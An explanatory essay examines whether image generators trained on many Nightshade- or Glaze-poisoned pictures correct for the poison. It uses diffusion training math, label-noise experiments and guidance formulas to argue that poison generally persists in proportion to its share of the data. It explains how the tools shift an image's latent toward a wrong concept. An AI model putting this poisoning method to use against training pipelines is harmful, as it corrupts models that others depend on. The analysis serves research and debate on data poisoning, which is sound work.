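# Does training correct for poisoned images once they become common?

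## The two claims, and how an image generator is trained

Data poisoning means planting altered examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something false. Its best-known use against image generators, the programs that turn a written prompt into a picture, is Nightshade, a free tool that Ben Zhao's team at the University of Chicago announced in October 2023 and released in January 2024. Developers train generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney on enormous collections of pictures from the web, often without the makers' permission. Nightshade lets an artist alter a picture's pixels before posting it. The picture looks the same to people, but a generator that trains on enough of these pictures begins to draw the wrong thing, such as a cat when the user asks for a dog. A training picture that someone has altered or mis-captioned to cause such errors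 is a *poisoned image*, and the small change to its pixel values is the *perturbation*.

People disagree about what happens once poisoned pictures become common. Zhao holds that Nightshade becomes more powerful as more people use it and make their own versions, according to a paraphrase in *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI*, the MIT Technology Review article that first presented the tool to the public. The argument is that training sets can run to billions of pictures, so a scrape that collects more poisoned ones does more damage. Zhao also conceded that an attacker would need thousands of poisoned pictures to do real harm to the largest models.

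The opposite view comes from a 2023 thread about that article on Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. A user posting as vidarh argued that developers need not look for poisoned images and should include them in training, because "the training process itself will eventually correct for it". A poisoning tool that became popular would defeat itself, vidarh argued, because so much of its output would enter training sets that later models would learn to cope with it, making the task harder for the next generation of tools. The comment reports no experiment, but its reasons amount to two separate arguments.

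One claim is that the perturbations cancel out as noise. A generator learns by matching pictures to text and by practising the removal of noise. According to vidarh, a poisoned image is "no different than e.g. compression artifacts, or noise" in that process. The web has many badly compressed dog pictures, and generators still draw dogs well enough.

The other argument is that the model learns to ignore the perturbation during training. In a later reply, vidarh wrote that the more altered pictures a training set holds, the better the model will ignore the alterations and still pick up the underlying style. The comparison is with *adversarial training*, in which developers deliberately train a model on perturbed inputs with correct labels so that it learns to resist the perturbation.

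Cancellation requires errors that point in no common direction, while learned disregard requires many examples of perturbations regular enough for training to pick up a pattern in them. A finding that supports one argument may therefore not support the other, or may count against it.

Zhao's side does not deny that random errors cancel out. Hackaday's *Creators Can Fight Back Against AI With Nightshade* (2024) explains that a dog picture sometimes happens to resemble a cat in the compressed form a generator trains on. Such accidents are normally too few and too random to matter, but Nightshade works by causing the same one repeatedly. The dispute over noise is therefore about whether the errors are consistent, which in practice depends on whether many separate users link the same word to the same wrong picture.

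RubberElectrons, a user in the Lemmy thread who reported little experience with neural networks, responded to the idea of learned disregard by asking how anyone could "train out" a corruption without access to some pristine data. It is a good question, because in adversarial training someone supplies the right answer alongside the perturbed input, whereas a scraped picture comes only with its caption. The comment that prompted the question relied on a broader claim, that a model can copy any style a person can see. That is true only if what a person sees in the picture reaches the part of the generator that learns, and in most current generators another network processes the picture first.

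### From a captioned picture to a trained generator

Suppose an artist posts a charcoal drawing of a dog, and the web page's code attaches the text "a drawing of a dog" to it. A scraper copies both. LAION, the public collection behind Stable Diffusion, contains about five billion such pairs from three billion web pages. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the people who assemble these collections typically remove only pairs whose caption is extremely short or scores badly on an automated check of whether text and picture match. Recent training sets are larger. *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jiang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes training on more than 20 billion pairs. A *concept* is a word, such as "dog", that recurs in the captions and that the model must link to some visual content. The model learns what a dog looks like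 only from the pictures that come with the word.

Most large generators use latent diffusion, a method that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* to reduce the computation needed for training. An *image encoder*, written $\mathcal{E}$, turns the picture $x$ into a much smaller block of numbers $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the *latent*, and a matching decoder turns latents back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a drawing 512 pixels square becomes a grid 64 positions square, with a few numbers at each position. Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder once, beforehand, and then reuse them for any number of generators. *MiniDog* (2026), a small project that trains a generator of dog breeds on four consumer graphics cards, keeps its encoder frozen, computes each picture's latent,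 and reuses the stored copy during training. The generator then learns from the stored latent and no longer uses the charcoal drawing itself.

The encoder exists partly to discard detail that people cannot perceive, so an arbitrary invisible perturbation may well vanish at this step. Nightshade and Glaze, an earlier tool from the same team, both compute their perturbations against an encoder so that a change too small to bother a viewer produces a large change in the latent.

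Next comes the noising step. The training program picks a random time step $t$, draws a block of random numbers $\epsilon$ from a bell curve, and mixes it into the latent:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar{\alpha}_t$ lies close to 1 at early steps, where the latent is almost clean, and close to 0 at late ones, where almost nothing but noise remains. The network then receives the mixture $z_t$, the time step and the caption $y$, and has to predict the noise. In the form that Rombach and colleagues give, the training objective is

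$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\tau_\theta$ a text encoder that converts the caption into numbers. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over training pairs, time steps and draws of noise. The program adjusts the network's weights to make this average squared error smaller, and repeats the process across the whole dataset.

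Many newer models use a variant called flow matching, in which the mixture moves along a straight line between the clean latent and noise, and the network predicts the difference between the two. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX among these models, and the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same kind of objective for Alibaba's Qwen-Image. Flow matching changes little for poisoning. Under either scheme, a line of algebra converts the network's prediction at any step into an estimate of the clean latent $z_0$, so both train the network to estimate the picture under the noise.

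This matters for the forum comment because "noise" here means only the $\epsilon$ that the program adds. The program knows its exact value and scores the network on recovering it. Nightshade adds its perturbation before the encoder runs, so the perturbation is part of $z_0$. Under the training objective, it belongs to the picture the network should recover. Learning to denoise therefore doesn't train the network to remove the perturbation from a given image. If poison cancels out, it must do so across many pictures that share a caption.

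The caption enters through a mechanism called *cross-attention*. At several layers the network computes a query $Q$ for each position in the noisy latent, and a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each piece of the caption. It then combines them as

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: the better a position's query matches the key for "dog", the more of the value for "dog" flows into that position. At late time steps the latent is so noisy that it hardly distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the caption is the best clue the network has. The weights that produce keys and values come out of the same training as everything else, so the link between the word and the animal is only as good as the pairs behind it. Some newer designs do without a separate cross-attention step; *MiniDog*, for instance, joins the caption's numbers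 and the noisy latent into one long sequence and lets the network relate any part to any other.

To produce a picture, the trained generator starts from pure noise, removes the noise step by step as guided by the user's prompt, and passes the resulting latent to the decoder.

A minority of models work directly on pixels, without an encoder. Jiang and colleagues call latent diffusion the de facto standard for large systems. When they trained both kinds under identical conditions, the pixel model learned more slowly and never caught up with the same amount of compute. They addressed this by training on latents first and switching to pixels late in training. Even a generator that ends up without an encoder may therefore have learned what "dog" means from encoded images.

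A poisoned image's effect also depends on where training starts. *Training from scratch* begins with random weights. *Continued training* updates a model that already draws dogs competently, and *fine-tuning* is continued training on a small set of pictures for a narrow purpose. Shan and colleagues estimate that the original training of Stable Diffusion took more than 277 months of processor time on a high-end graphics chip, costing around $600,000, whereas fine-tuning it to copy one artist takes as few as 20 pictures and under 20 minutes on a cheap home card. Twenty altered drawings that would be a negligible share of the original training data can therefore make up an entire fine-tuning set.

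vidarh had complained that tools of this kind are only ever tried on models that never met them before, "with at most fine-tuning". That is a fair description of Glaze. It is not quite fair to Nightshade, since Zhao's team tried it both on existing Stable Diffusion models and on a model that they trained from scratch, as MIT Technology Review reported.

### What Glaze and Nightshade do to a picture

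The Lemmy thread confused the two tools. The article under discussion was about Nightshade, but egeres linked to the Glaze paper as "the paper", and much of the argument that followed was about copying artists' styles.

Glaze came out in March 2023. Zhao's lab built it after the fantasy artist Kim Van Deun asked whether the group's earlier work against facial recognition could also protect art. It is meant to prevent *style mimicry*, in which someone fine-tunes a generator on an artist's work and can then use the artist's name to request new pictures in that style.

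Applied to the charcoal dog, Glaze works as follows. It first picks a target style $T$ that lies well away from the artist's own, for example an abstract painting style. An image model then redraws the picture in that style, keeping the dog and its pose; call the result $\Omega(x,T)$. Nobody publishes this version. It serves as a target for the search for a perturbation $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max(\text{LPIPS}(\delta) - p,\ 0)$$

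Here $\Phi$ is a feature extractor, in practice an image encoder of the kind described above. The left-hand term pulls the altered drawing's latent towards that of the abstract version. In the right-hand term, LPIPS measures how noticeable a change would be to a human viewer, and a penalty weighted by $\alpha$ applies once the change exceeds the budget $p$. Because the drawing and its abstract version show the same dog in the same place, the search mainly alters style and leaves the content mostly alone. A generator fine-tuned on the results still draws dogs when given the artist's name, but not in the artist's style.

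Shan and colleagues surveyed artists, and over 93% judged the protection effective. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures carried the perturbation, 87.2% still rated it a success. So three clean pictures for every altered one did not restore the style, at least in the judgment of other artists and with the small datasets used in fine-tuning. The team claims much less for large-scale training, and states on the Glaze project's website that the tool has little or no effect on styles that a base model already knows, such as impressionism or Van Gogh's.

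Nightshade targets the base model, the general-purpose generator that others fine-tune. It alters content, whereas Glaze alters style. In University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Zhao explains that a model learns what images show only from their labels, so if it is trained on enough dog pictures labelled as cats, it will identify dogs as cats.

The crude way to exploit this is *dirty-label* poison, which pairs a caption with a visibly wrong picture. Shawn Shan, the lead student author of the Nightshade paper, told Keegan in *Meet Nightshade* that if people post enough pictures of cats with the alt text "a picture of a dog", a model will start to associate the word "dog" with cats. He added that such pairs are fairly easy to remove, since people and many automated systems can tell that the caption is wrong.

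Nightshade produces *clean-label* poison, in which the image matches its caption to a human viewer but not in the model's encoding. The user's charcoal dog keeps its accurate caption. The tool chooses a *destination concept*, the wrong concept that the poison will tie to the word "dog", in this case "cat". According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Nightshade generates a picture of a cat with a model such as Stable Diffusion, then perturbs the drawing to move its latent towards the cat's, under a limit on visible distortion. The generator therefore trains on the word "dog" paired with a latent that resembles a cat's, which is close to what it would have received from the crude mislabelled pair.

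The match is only approximate, however. Shan and colleagues point out that a generator's encoder has to keep enough information to rebuild the picture, including objects, positions and colours, and that this makes its latents much harder to shift than those of a face-recognition system. Some information about the dog probably survives in the poisoned latent, and training would have to rely on it to recover the right concept from poisoned pictures alone.

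Nightshade's makers state a modest goal, quoted in MediaNama (2024): "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying artists for a licence becomes a sensible alternative. Shan told Keegan that artists also win, in a way, when developers detect poisoned images and leave them out, because the pictures then stay out of the model. The tool would be self-defeating in vidarh's sense only if a developer trained on the poisoned dog pictures and still got a generator that draws dogs, so filtering them out would not count.

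## What "removed" and "common" mean, and what the training objective implies

People who expect poison to disappear from a trained generator may mean any of five outcomes. The earlier example of the charcoal dog can illustrate them. Its caption is accurate, but Nightshade has pushed its latent towards a cat's.

In the simplest case, clean images far outnumber the poisoned ones. The scrape holds so many ordinary dog pictures that a few poisoned ones with catlike latents make no visible difference to what the generator draws. Training hasn't corrected the poison, which is harmless only because it is rare, and the model is less protected with each additional poisoned dog picture. The abundance of clean images is therefore a good reason to expect an unpopular tool to fail, but it can't support vidarh's argument that a popular tool defeats itself.

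Poison can also *cancel out*. In *disagreeing poison*, one artist's tool might tie "dog" to cats while another's ties it to lamps, and the model may learn neither association. In *agreeing poison*, every altered dog image ties "dog" to the same wrong concept.

A model that learns the perturbation as a harmless property of some pictures, like film grain, is closer to vidarh's idea of learned disregard. The generator may even reproduce the perturbation occasionally, but the dogs it draws still look like dogs.

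The image may also end up *useless but harmless*, meaning the model learns nothing true or false from it. The developer is then no better or worse off than if the artist had never posted it, and an artist who only wanted to keep their work out of the model has succeeded.

Sometimes people filter out poisoned images before training begins, which Nightshade's makers also regard as a kind of win for artists. If a filter misses half of the poisoned images, that half stays in the training data, and any of the other outcomes may follow.

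### Four measures of "common"

"Common" also has several possible meanings. It can refer to poison's *share of the dataset*, which is the fraction of all training images that are poisoned, or its *share of the concept*, which is the fraction of poisoned images among those whose captions name one concept. It can also refer to the *number of concepts* under attack or the *absolute number* of poisoned images.

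The two shares can differ greatly, because few captions name any given thing. In *Nightshade*, the paper that describes the tool, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION with 600 million captioned pictures. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions, or some 600,000, and "alien" in 0.0087%, or about 52,000. More than 92% of the nouns appear in fewer than 240,000 captions. Six thousand poisoned pictures would make up only 0.001% of the dataset, but about 1% of the pictures captioned "dog" if they were all of dogs, or about 10% of those captioned "alien" if they were all of aliens.

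A model also learns about dogs from captions that mention puppies, so the count for a single word understates the clean data that poison has to overcome. When Nightshade counted words with related meanings together, "dragon" rose from 0.049% of captions to 0.104%, and "portrait" from 0.17% to 3.28%. The combined figures predicted the difficulty of an attack better than the single-word figures did.

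A share of the dataset can make an attack look cheaper than it was, especially in small experiments. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, stamped a small pattern on pictures from other categories and gave them the caption of one target category. They supply the formula that converts one share into the other:

$$a = \frac{r\,N_{\text{other}}}{r\,N_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

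Here $r$ is the fraction of pictures outside the target category that they altered, $N_{\text{other}}$ and $N_{\text{target}}$ are the numbers of pictures outside and inside that category, and $a$ is the resulting share of the concept. One of their datasets has 15 categories of 200 pictures each, with binoculars as the target. At $r$ = 10%, there are 280 altered pictures and 200 real pictures of binoculars, so a nominal 10% attack controls 58% of the captions relevant to binoculars.

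With continued training, the poisoned share also depends on which data is counted. Shan and colleagues updated existing models on 100,000 new pairs, after those models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 images. If "dog" occurs in 0.1% of the new captions too, the update contains only about 100 clean dog images. Adding 100 poisoned ones would make up half of the images captioned "dog" in the update, but a tiny share of everything the model has trained on.

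The number of poisoned concepts also matters. A hundred poisoned images make up the same share of a concept's images whether attackers target that concept alone or 250 concepts, but Shan and colleagues found that the whole model deteriorated when Nightshade targeted 250. Artists can influence the absolute number of poisoned images, and journalists quote it, but it means little without the number of clean images. When the team added clean images of related concepts, the number of poisoned images an attack needed rose in proportion.

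### What the denoising loss rewards

The training objective scores a network on how well it recovers the picture under the noise. What the best possible network would do is easiest to derive in the form that Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022) use in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*. They add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a clean latent $x$, which gives $z = x + \sigma\epsilon$, and ask a denoiser $D$ for $x$ back:

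$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(x + \sigma\epsilon) - x \rVert_2^2$$

Suppose the training images with a caption $c$ have the latents $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Under enough noise, any of them could have produced the same $z$, and the denoiser can give only one answer. Because the loss adds up separate errors for each possible $z$, one can find the best answer for each $z$ on its own, by setting the derivative of the squared error to zero:

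$$\sum_i w_i(z)\,\big[D(z) - x_i\big] = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^*(z) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(z)\,x_i}{\sum_i w_i(z)}, \qquad w_i(z) = e^{-\lVert z - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

The best answer is an average of the training images, weighted more heavily towards those closer to $z$. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) gives the more general result that, for any data distribution, the loss has a single minimum, which is the average clean image given the noisy one.

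Averaging doesn't dilute the poison into a blur of dog and cat, because the average changes as the noise decreases. In a one-dimensional example, all clean dogs are at −1, all catlike ones are at +1, and one in ten is catlike. With heavy noise ($\sigma = 5$), a noisy value of 0.5 gives almost no information about the original image, so the ideal denoiser outputs −0.79, close to the overall average of −0.8. With light noise ($\sigma = 0.5$), the same value is strong evidence for the nearer image, and the output is +0.72. Sampling starts in heavy noise and ends in almost none, so finished samples land on −1 or +1, not in between, and one in ten lands on +1. Karras and colleagues show that, in general, the ideal denoiser's outputs give the direction in which the sampler should move at each noise level, and a sampler that exactly follows these directions reproduces the distribution of the training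 data.

An ideal generator therefore reproduces its data, poison included. If a share $a$ of the images captioned $c$ is poisoned, it learns

$$p(x \mid c) = (1-a)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x \mid c) + a\,p_{\text{poison}}(x \mid c)$$

The loss splits in the same way, into $(1-a)$ times the average error on clean images plus $a$ times the average error on poisoned ones. No term penalises the network for learning from the poisoned images. A network that never produced catlike latents for "dog" would have a higher loss than one that produced them a fraction $a$ of the time.

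The training objective therefore implies that a model should produce wrong pictures of a concept in proportion to the poisoned share of that concept's training images, even when most of the images are clean. If 2% of the dog images are poisoned, one dog prompt in fifty should produce a wrong picture, though experiments in which the poisoned images all point to the same wrong concept have found far higher rates. If the poisoned share is $a$ and the poison splits evenly among $k$ wrong concepts, each appears in only $a/k$ of the outputs, but the total share of wrong pictures is still $a$.

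The formula does not include the size of the dataset. A scrape of the same web that is twice as large collects twice as many poisoned and clean dog images, so $a$ does not change. Zhao's argument that bigger scrapes do more damage therefore depends on some property that the ideal learner lacks. His argument from wider use doesn't require such a property, because every new user of the tool raises $a$.

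In a latent diffusion model, $x$ is a latent, so $p_{\text{poison}}$ is a distribution over latents too. An ideal generator would sample from these latents and decode them into images. The result would be a cat only if the perturbation had moved the latent most of the way toward a cat's latent. Otherwise, it could be a flawed image of a dog.

Developers could change the loss to reduce the influence of outliers. Under squared error, an image's influence on the network grows with its error. Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, propose a loss that limits this influence, and Li and Dong (2026), in *Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising*, derive a family of losses that give less weight to samples with large errors. Li and Dong tested theirs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of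 tiny photographs, with 30% of the data contaminated. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better), fell from 93.0 with the ordinary loss to 77.5. That is still far worse than the FID below 2 that Karras and colleagues achieved on clean CIFAR-10, though they used a different network. Such a loss also gives less weight to unusual clean pictures. And poisoned images that agree with one another and make up a third of a concept's images should not stay hard to predict for long, after which their errors would no longer stand out.

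### A pattern that repeats

The mixture formula covers poison of any kind. A narrower case shows what happens to a perturbation that is the same everywhere. Let $d$ be a fixed pattern, such as a faint grid, that lands on a random share $p$ of the images regardless of what they show. Each image is then $x + b\,d$, where $b$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. If the clean images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (a table of how much the values vary, and vary together), the altered dataset has

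$$\text{mean} = \mu + p\,d, \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma + p(1-p)\,d\,d^T$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $b$, and $d\,d^T$ confines the extra variation to the direction of the grid. The factor is 0.09 when a tenth of the images carry the grid, peaks at 0.25 when half do, and falls back to 0.09 at nine tenths. At $p = 1$ the factor is zero because every image has the grid, and only the shift in the mean remains, at its full size.

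*An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that a linear denoiser, the simplest kind, depends on the data only through their mean and covariance. It cites earlier work that found that trained networks behave almost linearly at most noise levels. The best linear denoiser pulls a noisy image towards the mean. Along each direction, it keeps a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + \sigma^2)$ of the image's deviation from the mean, where $\lambda$ is the variance of the data in that direction.

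For illustration, suppose clean pictures hardly vary in the direction of the grid ($\lambda = 0.01$), the grid has length 1, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. A denoiser trained on clean data keeps 9% of any trace of the grid and removes the rest as noise, as vidarh expects. When half of the training images carry the grid, $\lambda$ rises to 0.26 and the denoiser keeps 72%. When all of them carry it ($p = 1$), the denoiser again keeps 9%, but it now measures deviations from a mean that contains the grid, so it adds the grid to every image.

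A very common perturbation does fade from the training signal in one sense, because it contributes less and less variation once more than half the images contain it. But the average amount of grid in the output, $p\,d$, keeps rising as $p$ increases, so the model isn't learning to ignore the perturbation. Perturbations that point in random directions average to zero, so they don't change the mean, but they also add to the covariance.

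Nightshade's perturbations differ from image to image, so they form no fixed pattern in pixels. They may come closer to a fixed pattern in latent space when the poisoned dog images all target cats, because each perturbation then shifts its image's latent in roughly the same direction.

### Why a classifier can ignore what a generator draws

Learned disregard does occur in classifiers, the networks that label pictures. A classifier estimates $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of a label given a picture. If the grid appears equally often on dogs and on cats, it is no evidence for either label, and the classifier with the lowest loss ignores it. A generator estimates $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of a picture given a caption. The grid is part of the picture $x$ that the generator has to produce, so its independence from the caption means only that the generator should draw it equally often for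 every caption.

*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) describes this contrast for *data augmentation*, the practice of distorting training pictures to stretch a small dataset. A classifier trained on rotated or noisy pictures becomes less sensitive to rotation and noise. A generative adversarial network (GAN), an older kind of generator that learns by trying to fool a second network, starts to produce rotated or noisy pictures, even if none of the originals had noise. *Commonality in Natural Images Rescues GANs* (2022) reports that a GAN trained with an augmentation that blanks out part of each picture drew unwanted grey boxes in many of its outputs. The GAN's FID, the usual quality score, still improved, so it did not reveal the problem.

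Diffusion models behave similarly. In one test, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on data that included correctly captioned pictures with a pattern added. The model still drew the right object for each prompt, but the pattern appeared in a larger share of its outputs than of the training pictures.

Developers can keep a generator from drawing a distortion if they know what the distortion is. In their GAN work, Karras and colleagues applied the same random distortions to generated pictures as to real ones before the second network compared them. When the distortions were random quarter turns, the generator drew upright pictures as long as the probability of applying a turn stayed below about 0.85. In their later diffusion work, Karras and colleagues gave the network an extra input that recorded how they had distorted each training picture, and set that input to zero when sampling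 so that the network would draw undistorted pictures. A scraped Nightshade picture has no such record, and its caption is the same as a clean picture's.

### Where real generators depart from the ideal

A network that reached the exact minimiser $D^*$ would be a poor generator, because on a finite dataset it would only copy the training images. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale portraits to find out why this rarely happens. Good samples appeared after about the same amount of training whatever the size of the dataset, while copying began later, after a time proportional to the number of images. With billions of images, training presumably ends long before copying begins. The network instead learns a smoothed version of the data, which still contains the poison, though not necessarily in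 the exact proportion $a$.

Short training could in principle keep a model from learning some of the poison. In Wang and Pehlevan's linear theory, a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long to learn, so the network learns a faint or rare pattern late. It learns a more common pattern sooner, which works against self-correction. In the grid example, going from a tenth of the images to half raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.26 and should make the grid appear about 2.6 times as fast. The theory's predictions held in fully connected networks. In convolutional U-Nets, the type of network inside Stable Diffusion, many directions emerged almost at once, so we can't rely on these networks to learn the poison late.

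Limited capacity also undermines the assumption that each caption has its own distribution. The model uses the same weights for "dog", "puppy" and "husky", and Shan and colleagues found that poisoning "dog" also corrupted the other two. The poisoned share of one word's images therefore doesn't put a firm limit on the damage.

Users also rarely get a plain sample from what the model has learned. Generators such as Stable Diffusion use *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in a paper of that name, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program blanks out the caption of a random fraction of the pictures, so that one network learns to denoise both with a caption and without. At each step of sampling, the network makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

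$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z)$$

The weight $w$ sets how much guidance exaggerates the difference between the predictions with and without the caption. If both predictions were exact, this would steer samples roughly towards $p(x \mid c)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, which favours pictures whose caption would be easy to guess. Stronger guidance also reduces variety. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports that the diversity of Stable Diffusion 1.4's outputs drops as the guidance weight rises from 3.5 to 7.5.

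Guidance can push poison either way. Under the formula, the odds of a poisoned result against a clean one are

$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \left[\frac{p(c \mid \text{poisoned})}{p(c \mid \text{clean})}\right]^w$$

Say a dataset has 1,000 pictures captioned "dog", of which 100 have latents indistinguishable from a cat's, and 1,000 ordinary cats captioned "cat". Only 100 of the 1,100 catlike latents are captioned "dog", while practically all doglike latents are. Without guidance, one "dog" prompt in ten produces a cat. With guidance at $w = 1$, one in a hundred does, because the ordinary cats make "dog" an unlikely caption for a catlike latent.

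The effect reverses for a perturbation that occurs with only one caption, because its presence makes that caption easier to guess. Pan and colleagues created such a case by giving every stamped picture the target category's caption. Raising the guidance weight increased the proportion of outputs with the stamp, although the poisoning ratio mattered more. Nightshade's latents only approximate a cat's, so guidance might suppress or favour them, depending on whether the network can tell them from the latents of real cats.

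## When poisoned images disagree: whether they cancel out

The argument that poisoned images cancel out depends on artists failing to coordinate. A commenter on Lemmy, replying to a post of the article *Data poisoning*, gave an example. If you draw cartoon cats and push them towards dogs, while a friend paints pointillist cats and pushes them towards horses, the two efforts "become noise and not signal". A model also learns what "cartoon" and "pointillism" look like, so each artist would also have to agree with most others working in the same style. The number of agreements needed multiplies with every attribute, and the commenter dismissed poisoning as something that works only in the laboratory.

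The argument that disagreeing poisoned images cancel out assumes that artists who don't coordinate will poison their images toward different targets. It also assumes that a poisoned image has to be wrong about style as well as subject, and that errors in different directions leave the correct concept intact.

The assumption about style is the weakest. According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade Software User Guide*, the tool poisons only one concept per image, and a photo of a girl in a forest should probably just have the tag "girl". If the cartoonist and the pointillist both push their cats towards dogs, a model learns the same error about the word "cat" from both, whatever it learns about "cartoon". The style words weren't the target, though they may well survive because cartoons of cats, cars and castles would be pushed in different directions.

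### Counting votes

Classifiers are where the argument works best. Suppose a dataset has $K$ classes, and someone changes the labels on a share $h$ of each class's pictures, spreading the wrong labels evenly over the other $K-1$ classes. The true label then occurs with frequency $1-h$ and each wrong label with frequency $h/(K-1)$. The true label is still the most common one as long as

$$1-h > \frac{h}{K-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

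With ten classes, the correct label can remain the most common with up to 90% of the labels wrong, if the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes. If all the changed labels go to a single class, the condition becomes $1-h > h$, where $h$ is the fraction of labels changed, and the limit drops to one half.

If 60 of 100 dog pictures are mislabeled and the wrong labels are spread evenly over ten other classes, each of those classes gets six pictures and "dog" is still the most common label with 40. With an even spread over these eleven classes, "dog" stays the most common label until about 91% of the pictures are mislabeled. If all 60 are labeled "cat" instead, "cat" outnumbers "dog" by 60 to 40.

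Real networks come close to these limits. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a convolutional network recognised 91% of the test digits after training with 100 randomly labelled pictures for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct and 89% were wrong, just under the limit of 90%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every clean one. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the right label was among the network's top five guesses more than 70% of the time with five random labels for every clean one.

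Rolnick and colleagues then varied how often the wrong labels agreed. On MNIST, with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, they made one wrong label more common in steps until it was as common as the right label. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until the two labels were almost equally common. The results were similar whether or not the favoured wrong label was a digit that networks often confuse with the right one. The experiment stopped when the two were equally common. Beyond that point the wrong label would be the most common, so a network that learns its data well should give the wrong answer.

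This tolerance requires more clean data as the noise increases. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels at $\alpha = 10$ and about 10,000 at $\alpha = 50$. Rolnick and colleagues also found that losing correct examples does more harm than adding wrong ones, and their main experiments only added wrong ones. A popular poisoning tool would do both, since an artist who adopts it posts an altered picture in place of a clean one. They also stress that they studied only noise that wasn't designed to do damage.

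### Why a generator doesn't take a vote

Rolnick and colleagues explain the result much as the forum commenter would. Training updates a network on a batch of pictures at a time. Within a batch, the updates from random labels pull in different directions and "roughly cancel out", while those from correct labels add up. Larger batches made the network more robust, as this explanation predicts. For an infinitely large batch with $m$ classes, the loss becomes

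$$-\frac{1}{1+\alpha}\,\log \hat{y}_{\text{true}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m(1+\alpha)}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log \hat{y}_k$$

where $\hat{y}_k$ is the probability that the network gives to label $k$. The second term comes from the noise and is smallest when all the labels are equally probable.

The total loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label frequencies in the data. For MNIST at $\alpha = 100$, that means 10.9% for the right digit and 9.9% for each of the other nine. The wrong labels flatten the learned probabilities almost completely rather than cancelling out. Accuracy stays high only because a classifier outputs its most probable label. If it chose a label at random according to its probabilities, it would be wrong 89% of the time.

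A generator samples at random from what it has learned. Suppose 60 of 100 pictures captioned "dog" are poisoned, and the perturbations move their latents all the way to their destinations. By the mixture formula derived earlier, a generator that samples from its data draws the wrong thing for 60% of "dog" prompts, whether the poison has ten destinations or one. Disagreement only changes what the wrong pictures show. If the poison is split evenly among ten destinations, 6% of the results are cats, 6% are lamps, and so on, instead of 60% being cats. The two kinds of poisoning are about equally useful to an artist who wants to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive.

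In another experiment, Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with images of pure static under random labels, and the classifier's accuracy didn't fall at any noise level. Classifiers aren't asked to label static, so learning random labels for it does them no harm. Generators again differ, because a generator that trains on static captioned "dog" learns to draw static.

Disagreeing errors partly cancel under the heaviest noise, where the best denoiser outputs roughly the average of all pictures with the caption. Suppose the clean dogs' latent is at the origin and each destination is at a distance $L$ from it, at right angles to the others. With 60% of the pictures poisoned, a single destination moves the average latent by $0.6L$, while ten destinations move it by only about $0.19L$, so disagreement leaves the estimate much closer to a dog. But the total variance around the average grows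 from $0.24L^2$ with one destination to $0.56L^2$ with ten, and finished samples still land on either a dog or one of the destinations.

Classifier-free guidance brings back part of the vote, because it favours pictures whose caption would be easy to guess. Suppose each destination concept also has 100 ordinary pictures under its own caption. With ten destinations, only 6 of the 106 catlike latents have the caption "dog"; with one destination, 60 of 160 do. At a guidance weight of $w = 1$, the odds formula for guidance gives

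$$\frac{60}{40}\times\frac{6}{106} \approx 0.085 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{60}{40}\times\frac{60}{160} \approx 0.56$$

which correspond to wrong pictures about 8% of the time with ten destinations and 36% with one.

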